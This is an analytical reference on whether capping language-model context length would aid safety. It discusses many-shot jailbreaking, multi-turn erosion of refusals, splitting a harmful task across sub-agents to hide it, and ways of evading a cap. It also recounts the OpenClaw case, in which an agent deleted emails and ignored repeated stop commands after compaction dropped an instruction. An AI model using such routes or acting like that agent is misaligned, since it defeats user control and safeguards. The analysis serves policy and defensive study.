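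ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on security risks from advanced AI, set out a plan, *A Narrow Path*, that would require AI models to be bounded and predictable. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, includes "No Unbounded AIs" among its proposed prohibitions. This would bar developers from building or releasing systems unless "a robust safety case can be made regarding their capabilities of concern".

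That bound applies to capabilities, and the submission does not mention context length. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly defines a system as unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out a catastrophe. A length cap would not satisfy either definition by itself, because shortening a model's context window would not remove any knowledge it has of how to make a weapon. The part of ControlAI's plan closest to a design domain is a licence for applications, which would require developers to declare what they will use a model for and in which sector.

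A length cap could still support the claim in a safety case that the developer has tested the model at every length the service accepts.

### Testing up to the limit

Complete testing is impossible at any useful context length, since even a cap of 4,000 tokens leaves about 10^20,000 possible inputs. But if the cap equals the length of the longest tested input, the developer no longer has to assume that results from short inputs hold for long ones, and an adversary can't use inputs longer than those tested.

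Anthropic's researchers concluded that ordinary safety training stopped many-shot jailbreaking when the attack used only a handful of examples, but failed once longer context windows allowed many more. A developer who had tested only the short version would have reached a conclusion that held for a 4,000-token model but not for its longer-context successor.

A low cap on context length also makes thorough testing more affordable. The tests at ten lengths would cost $176,000 for a 4,000-token window, compared with $44 million for a million-token one. The developer could spend the difference on more varied tests or on people who try to break the model.

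However, the gain comes from matching the cap to the longest length tested, so a developer could also get it by testing all the way to a million tokens. Tests that find no failures at a given length also don't show that the model is safe from a determined attacker at that length.

### A safe length for many-shot jailbreaking

When Anthropic published its study in 2024, it acknowledged that limiting the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Its researchers also partly supported a limit in the study, where they remarked that training that raises C, the starting level in the power law, might be enough for models with a bounded context.

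A developer can use the power law to estimate how short the cap would have to be. In the earlier invented case, K is 0 and a is 0.5, so the average of −log P, written NLL for negative log-likelihood, is C/√n after n examples. If each harmful answer is a single word, the probability of that word is the probability that the attack works, and e^(−NLL) is a rough measure of the attack's success. To keep this measure below 1 per cent, the developer must keep NLL above ln(100), or about 4.6, so n must be less than (C/4.6)².

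At about 273 tokens per example, as estimated earlier from Anthropic's longest inputs, the safe lengths are:

| C | Examples the cap can allow | Approximate cap in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | none is safe |
| 8 | 3 | 800 |
| 16 | 12 | 3,300 |
| 32 | 48 | 13,000 |

Doubling C allows four times as many examples, which is why training that only raises C looks attractive for a model with a short window. But the reverse is also true, and anything that halves C shrinks the safe length to a quarter. Anthropic's researchers found two ways in which this could happen. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with an unrelated jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every length they tested. Changing the format of the examples also shifted C, apparently in the attacker's favour, and left a about the same. (A third combination, with text that a computer had optimised to weaken refusals, had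 mixed results.)

Even without such combinations, the table overstates how much protection the cap gives, for two reasons. The first is that e^(−NLL) understates the average success rate. Suppose an attacker has two requests, one with a −log P of 1 (a 37 per cent chance of success) and the other with 8.2 (about 0.03 per cent). The NLL is the average of the two, 4.6, so e^(−NLL) is 1 per cent, but the average success rate is 18 per cent. The true rate equals e^(−NLL) if all requests are equally hard, and is higher otherwise.

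The size of the examples also matters. The 273 tokens come from requests with long answers, while the calculation assumes one-word answers. In Anthropic's personality test, the examples given to Llama 2 could have averaged no more than 32 tokens each, so 12 of them would take up fewer than 400 tokens. Because a cap limits tokens rather than examples, the developer would have to base it on the shortest examples that work.

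These values are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones for its own model. If *a* were much lower, or *K* well above zero, the model could safely have a longer window.

### What the theorem on prompt length would require

A cap on context length avoids the result of Wolf and colleagues' theorem only if the prompt the theorem requires is longer than the cap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each sentence is 20 tokens long and provides 0.5 nats of evidence for the ill-behaved component. A 4,000-token window then holds 200 sentences, which provide 100 nats. The cap helps only if the ill-behaved component's initial weight is below about e^(−100), or one in 10^43.

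Wolf and colleagues' estimates of this weight for Llama 2 were no lower than e^(−30). Even at e^(−30), 60 sentences of 0.5 nats each would make the odds even, and they would fit in 1,200 tokens. Under the theorem, that experiment needed only two to eight much stronger sentences, which would take up 40 to 160 tokens.

A weight below e^(−100) would not prove the model safe either, because the theorem doesn't rule out shorter prompts that work.

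The table extends these calculations to longer caps. The testing cost covers a million tests at each of ten lengths. The third column gives the C needed to keep the invented many-shot attack below 1 per cent, at 273 tokens per example.

| Cap in tokens | Cost of testing | C needed | Weight of the ill-behaved component must be below about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | $176,000 | 18 | e^(−100) |
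| 16,000 | $704,000 | 35 | e^(−400) |
| 100,000 | $4.4 million | 88 | e^(−2,500) |
| 1,000,000 | $44 million | 279 | e^(−25,000) |

As the cap rises, the resources needed for testing grow in proportion to it, while C grows only with its square root. The required weight shrinks exponentially, so a cap is no practical defence against the theorem at the context lengths customers now expect.

### Attacks that fit under any cap

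No usable cap on context length would block a request for a dangerous recipe, which can fit in one sentence. A cap also would not stop someone from spreading a harmful aim over two short passages, which often worked in Fu and colleagues' tests even without padding.

A 4,000-token window can also hold a short conversation. It fits exactly six turns of the invented chat from the start of this reference, and most of the decline in refusals that Salmani and Lewis measured occurred within six turns.

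### What users and reviewers would lose

By Google's conversion rates, 4,000 tokens is about six pages of text or 120 lines of code. With a limit that short, a lawyer could not give the model a long contract in one piece, and a programmer could not show it most of a project. A cap that kept out 100 harmful examples would also limit harmless in-context learning, since it would keep out 100 sorted customer complaints of the same length.

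Some safety measures rely on long inputs. A company that suspects a chatbot has gradually encouraged a user's delusion needs to examine the whole conversation. A reviewer who saw only the latest message could easily miss the problem, and splitting the conversation into short pieces could both hide a pattern that runs across them and raise more false alarms.

A developer could cap the context length of the model that talks to customers and exempt the one that reviews conversations. The reviewer might only have to answer "safe" or "unsafe", so it would have no dangerous instructions to give. The developer would still have to test it at full length, because an attacker may have written part of what it reads.

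### The case that models don't need long contexts

The strongest evidence that a cap would reduce performance only slightly comes from an Nvidia paper, *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 sets of tests. Six involved long series of actions, such as fixing bugs in real software, and seven involved long documents.

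For the long series of actions, the researchers set a total context limit, such as 16,000 tokens, and a lower threshold, such as 12,000. When the context reached the threshold, the model wrote a summary and continued in a new context that held only the original task and that summary. The researchers stored the long documents as files, and the model searched them for keywords and then read passages of at most 8,000 characters at a time.

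The table compares each model's score with the full context and with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Test | Opus 4.5, full | Opus 4.5, 16,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | GPT-5.6 Sol, 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (facts from several Wikipedia articles) | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
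| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases and papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER (finding and tracking facts) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |

Many of the small differences could be due to chance, particularly on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks. The losses on FRAMES look real, because both models did worse at all four limits tested.

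The large gains on documents may overstate the method's benefit. RULER's inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, both longer than Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. Newer models also read long inputs much better than these two models, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on MRCR show, so searching may now have less of an advantage over reading everything.

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) supports the same general conclusion with a newer model. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose which of four replies best suited a user, given a chat history of about 157,000 characters. They chose correctly 43 and 54 per cent of the time with the full history, and 20 and 22 per cent with none. Compared with the full history, showing them only the passages with relevant evidence raised both scores by nearly 16 points, while showing them only the first half lowered both by 6 to 7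 points, so which text they saw mattered more than how much. When text was selected for relevance, about 5 per cent of the history was enough to match the full-history scores. This is roughly 2,000 tokens, which would fit under even a 4,000-token cap.

#### Who would save money

Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models and found that the same chips produced 3.6 to 7 times as many tokens per second with a window of 16,000 tokens as with one of 256,000.

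Customers would benefit only if the companies that run models passed the savings on. The paper's largest savings, up to 233 times, assume lower prices for short windows. At current prices, the 16,000-token limit cut the bill for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified from $420 to $313 but raised the bill for GPT-5.6 Sol from $168 to $203, partly because writing summaries takes extra output.

#### Where short contexts did worse

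Smaller models did less well with a context limit. All five open-weight models that Belcak and colleagues tested this way solved fewer software bugs with a 16,000-token limit. The share solved by Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 per cent, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries. With a 48,000-token limit, it solved 49.2 per cent. A single cap for every model would therefore hurt some developers far more than others.

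Models also differ in how they react as they approach a limit. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) gave models a budget of 64,000 tokens and warned them when it was running out. GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi models mostly summarised their work and continued. Opus usually stopped and gave an answer, which could leave a long task unfinished.

Summaries lose information, and Belcak and colleagues admit that it is easy to invent tasks that an agent would fail as a result. For example, an agent that watches thousands of coin tosses can't fit every result into a short summary, so it may be unable to say later how a particular toss landed. Their remedy is to save the whole history in a file that the model can search. They also note that when a person works alongside an agent, summaries can drop preferences the person stated earlier. Most of their tests didn't include such a person, and they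 don't rule out tasks for which a long context is better.

None of the 13 tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests after its context has been summarised. The closest was a customer-service test in which agents had to follow company policy. Even with an 8,000-token limit, both models scored within a point of their full-context results. But the summaries that worked best for finishing a task kept only what the model would need next. If a user revealed a harmful purpose early on, such a summary might leave it out. A developer who adopted a short cap would have to tell the model to preserve signs of danger, much as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, and then test whether the model did so.

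#### Capability under a short cap

The limits in the Nvidia experiments ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. In the many-shot calculation, a cap had to be about 3,300 tokens or less to be effective against the attack, unless training had raised C well above 16. So the evidence that a cap has little downside comes mostly from lengths at which it would do little to stop that attack.

The same experiments are also evidence that limiting context length wouldn't reliably limit capability. In the most extreme version, the model updated its summary after every action and discarded everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 75 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, three fewer than with its full history, and its context peaked at about 8,000 tokens on a typical task. An agent that can finish long legitimate tasks this way could also finish long harmful ones, if it didn't refuse them.

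## Can a limit on context length be enforced?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce a limit on the length of each call, and outsiders can check the limit with a few test messages. Limiting how much text a model works through over many calls is much harder, because agents routinely pass summaries and notes from one context window to the next. A developer also can't enforce a limit on people who download a model's weights and run it themselves.

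### The limit on a single call

A service can enforce a context limit by counting the tokens in each request and rejecting any request over the limit before the model runs. Anthropic's API already does this for inputs longer than the context window, returning the message "prompt is too long". To enforce a lower limit, a developer would mainly have to change the maximum number of tokens.

An auditor could read the context limit in the service's configuration. The auditor could also check the logs for the longest request the service had answered, since the API reports the tokens used with every response. Another test would be to open an ordinary account and send one input just under the limit and another just over it. Those two calls would be strong evidence because the check is a simple comparison, whereas showing that a model rarely misbehaves can take hundreds of thousands of tests without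 a failure.

Test calls can also show what a published context window includes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to send 320,000 tokens to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which has a stated window of 400,000, and kept getting errors. OpenAI probably reserves part of the window for the reply, as it does with GPT-6 Astra. A rule would therefore have to specify whether its limit covers only the input or also the reply. It would also have to specify a tokenizer, because token counts for the same text differ between models.

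A test call shows only the context limit for the account that makes it. A provider could give some customers a longer window, so an auditor would need the configuration and complete logs for every way of accessing the model.

### From one window to the next

Anthropic says that most paying Claude users with code execution switched on rarely see a length error, because the app summarises earlier messages as the context window fills. Each call stays within the limit while the conversation continues past it. Several methods can do this, and they differ in what they carry over.

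#### Compaction

According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a developer can request a compaction summary at any point or set a token count that triggers one. The developer can also keep the latest turns word for word. The summary usually preserves the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. The exact wording of the older text is lost, along with any detail the summary leaves out.

Suppose an agent has to read 2 million tokens of documents under a cap of 100,000 tokens, passing on a 5,000-token summary each time. The first window has room for 95,000 tokens of documents, because the agent needs the rest to write its summary. Later windows must hold the old summary as well as the new one, which leaves 90,000. The agent therefore needs 23 windows, with 22 summaries between them:

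95,000 + 21 × 90,000 + 15,000 = 2,000,000

No call exceeds the cap, so no violation would appear in the logs, yet the final answer can depend on any part of the 2 million tokens. Writing and rereading the summaries adds only 11 per cent to the text processed. The agent loses detail, because the last summary has to condense 1,985,000 tokens, nearly 400 for each token it contains.

Small losses also accumulate across summaries. If each summary independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a particular instruction, the chance that all 22 kept it would be 0.95^22, or about 32 per cent.

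#### Saved memory

An agent can also write notes to a store outside the window and read them back later. The notes keep their exact wording across any number of windows, but the agent loses anything it didn't save, and a note helps only if the agent reads it.

Saving material outside the context window is now routine. *Compaction*, which documents a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a setting that warns a model to save material before a summary replaces it. OpenAI and Amazon have announced a service to manage agents' memories, tool connections and permissions, according to The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. External memory can grow far larger than any context window, and a model with unlimited memory can in principle run any program.

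#### Retrieval from files

In retrieval, the full text stays in files, and a search program loads only the passages that seem relevant. Anthropic uses this method for Claude's projects so that people can work with more material than fits in the window. The model receives the chosen passages word for word, but nothing that the search missed. Retrieval therefore works better for questions whose answer is in one or two places than for questions about every line.

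#### Handing work to other agents

An agent can pass part of a task to a second agent, which starts with a fresh context window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the first agent pauses and the second receives only the request written for it. The second agent sees the user's instructions only if the first copies them into that request. It sends back only its answer, so the first agent doesn't see how it reached that answer.

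Two dozen such agents could read 2 million tokens between them without any one exceeding a 100,000-token cap. Dividing the work could also hide a harmful aim, because each agent might see only a part of the work that looks harmless.

#### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) took this further by letting a model write programs that call it. The long text stays outside the window, and the model at first receives little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, runs a model on each piece and stores the results.

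Tests of GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, show how much the choice of method matters. One set of questions came with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. The other set used only 32,000 tokens, but the model had to compare nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | 6–11 million tokens | 32,000 tokens, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole text in the window | 0 (too long) | 0.1 |
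| Agent with a search tool | 51.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 70.5 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level deep | 91.3 | 58.0 |
| Recursive calls, up to three levels deep | 92.0 | 76.0 |

Compaction used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to write the summaries, and might have done better with a stronger one. Compaction's near-zero score on the pairs still makes sense, because a summary drops details that a later comparison needs. On the very long texts, a coding agent that could search a file did as well as the recursive method.

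A cap on the context length of each call would do little to limit a system whose main model can start further calls. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the main model's context, a cap of 100,000 tokens allows about 100 steps, but each step can start any number of further calls.

#### Test-time training

Test-time training carries text forward in the model's weights. This is an exception to the rule that weights stay fixed while people use a model. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model with 3 billion weights in which attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens it reads, the model adjusts some of its weights so that it would have predicted those tokens better:

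W ← W − η × g

Here W is the set of adjustable weights, g is the direction in which the average prediction error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step.

On texts of 128,000 tokens, this model predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention, but it retained only the gist of the text. In three tests that asked for a number or code hidden in a text of that length, it was right 3 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 99 per cent for the model with full attention.

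Other methods keep more detail. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) turned each document into a small add-on to a model's weights. The model could then almost always find a hidden fact in texts more than four times as long as its window, without the text in its context. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) adds weight updates to existing models, so developers don't have to train a new one from scratch.

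An auditor counting the tokens in a call to a model like Charakorn's would see only a short question. The developer's tests would also be less informative, because the weights that answer the user would no longer be the ones tested. These are research systems, but companies have a reason to adopt them. According to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, the method of Tandon and colleagues is 35 times faster than full attention at 2 million tokens.

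### When a summary loses a safety instruction

A cap can cause harm because it forces an agent to rely on summaries, and a summary may leave out an instruction that was restraining the agent. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described what seems to be such a case. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer, to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, said that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and continued after she told it three times to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it herself.

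Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue gave this explanation herself but was not sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop.

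Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After its context was compacted at 100,000 tokens and the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary omitted the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because some summaries described the task as deleting emails rather than suggesting deletions.

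The researchers then planted 15 different instructions in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent in one setting but less than 7 per cent in another. The test was harsh in one respect, because each long chat was made of about 128 shorter ones, and an instruction from the first might reasonably seem out of date by the last. But the summaries also did badly on real coding sessions, where no method kept more than 29 per cent of the 126 instructions that came from the original requests.

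Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested agents based on seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. The agents never broke a rule while it was in the context, but after compaction they broke rules in 30 per cent of trials. In a comparison across five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary still contained the rule and 38 per cent when it didn't.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to a workplace, but by only 6 points for rules that matched the models' safety training, such as not revealing personal data. Chen's summaries were very short, which made them more likely to omit the rule. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

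When Chen's software put the rules back into the context after each compaction, which took only about 47 tokens, the agents stopped breaking them. Rules also survived in a system prompt that the software didn't summarise. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's instructions in a separate list, which preserved more than 90 per cent of them. Without such a safeguard, compaction can remove a rule and leave any drift in place, since Ding and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably reset drift.

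It isn't clear whether a lower cap would make these losses more common, because Wang and colleagues measured individual summaries and not whole sessions. In tool-using sessions, summaries of 10,000-token contexts kept up to about 90 per cent of instructions, while the best open-weight model kept 36 per cent at 100,000 tokens. But a 10,000-token cap would require about ten summaries for every one under a 100,000-token cap. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would survive all ten 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), almost the same as for the single long summary.

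### Open-weight models

An open-weight model also has a maximum length, but it comes from training, and anyone who runs the model can raise it.

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the model needs a way to mark each token's position. Many models use rotary position embedding. It splits the list of numbers that stands for a token into pairs and treats each pair like the hand of a clock, which turns a little further with each position in the text. When attention compares two tokens, the result depends on the angle between their hands, and so on the distance between the tokens. Pair j turns by this angle per token:

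θ_j = 10000^(−2j/d) radians

Here d is the length of the list, which was 128 in Meta's first 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. That model's fastest hand goes round once in about six tokens and its slowest in about 54,000. Meta trained the model on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest hand covers less than 4 per cent of a circle. Longer texts turn that hand to angles that didn't occur in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* that the hands that fail are those that didn't complete a full turn during training.

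The failure is abrupt. This LLaMA model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from about 7 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's context window can be extended by scaling the positions in long texts down to the range used in training. To extend a window from L to L′ tokens, the method replaces each position m with m × L/L′. Going from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, for example, gives token 16,000 the position 1,000. After 1,000 steps of further training, perplexity at 32,768 tokens was 6.8, better than the original model's 7.2 at 2,048. *YaRN* (2023) refined the method by scaling the slowly rotating components of the position encoding and leaving the fastest unchanged.

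Such extensions can be inexpensive. In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) extended Llama 3.1 8B from 128,000 tokens to 4 million in about 13 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 chips, plus half an hour of training to follow instructions. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that would cost about $10,000. The extended model found a hidden number every time at lengths up to 4 million tokens, and its scores on ordinary tests changed little, but none of the tests measured refusals.

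Developers often use far more training tokens to extend context windows than Xu and colleagues' one billion. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives figures of 20 to 800 billion. By contrast, *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation* (2025) reports extending Llama 3 8B's window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens with no further training.

Some developers explain how to extend a model's context window. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, says its Qwen3.5-4B handles 262,144 tokens as released and about a million if the user edits a configuration file or changes a launch setting. It warns that the change may make the model worse on short texts.

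A law could still cap the context length that companies offer when they sell access to open-weight models, and an auditor could test their services like any other. The cap would have little effect on someone running the model privately. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so they wouldn't need a long context to get past its safety training.

### What a rule would have to define

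A rule on context length could limit the tokens in each call, the information carried between calls or the number of turns each user gets. The choice would affect who could check compliance and who would have a reason to evade the rule.

| What the rule limits | Who could check it | Who would gain by evading it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per call | the provider, its customers and any auditor with an account | providers that sell long windows, and developers whose products need them |
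| Information carried between calls | whoever runs the software around the model, often not the provider | developers of agents for long tasks, and anyone spreading a harmful task over many calls |
| Turns per user | the company that runs the app, if it can tell its users apart | people who want to keep talking or to wear down refusals, and companies that profit from long chats |

A rule limiting tokens per call would have to state whether images, cached text, reasoning and the reply all count, as they do toward Anthropic's limit. It would also have to cover text that a service had converted into an add-on to the model's weights. Providers would have little need to break the rule, because they could lower the window and sell compaction or memory instead.

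Information carried between calls is much harder to measure. In the example with 2 million tokens, the 22 summaries total 110,000 tokens, which a service could count if it wrote them itself. But a file name of ten tokens can give an agent access to millions more, so the rule would also have to count everything the agent reads back. The provider often can't see this. If a customer's own program keeps the notes, the provider receives separate requests and may not know that they belong to one task. A daily limit on tokens per account would be easier to enforce, but a busy office would reach it long before a patient attacker who spread the work across several accounts.

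Turns are easy to count in a chat app, but the number of user messages is a poor measure of how long an agent's context gets. In the research tasks that Wang and colleagues used, a single user message led to an average of about 310 turns of reasoning and tool use, and 100,000 tokens. A rule limiting turns would have to cover the agent's steps as well as the user's messages.

Enforcing a limit would also require identifying the user. Under Bing's five-turn cap, people could start new topics until they reached the daily limit. Current laws avoid this problem because they require reminders rather than caps. To enforce a strict limit per person, a company would have to stop people from opening second accounts, which could mean checking the identity of everyone who uses the service.
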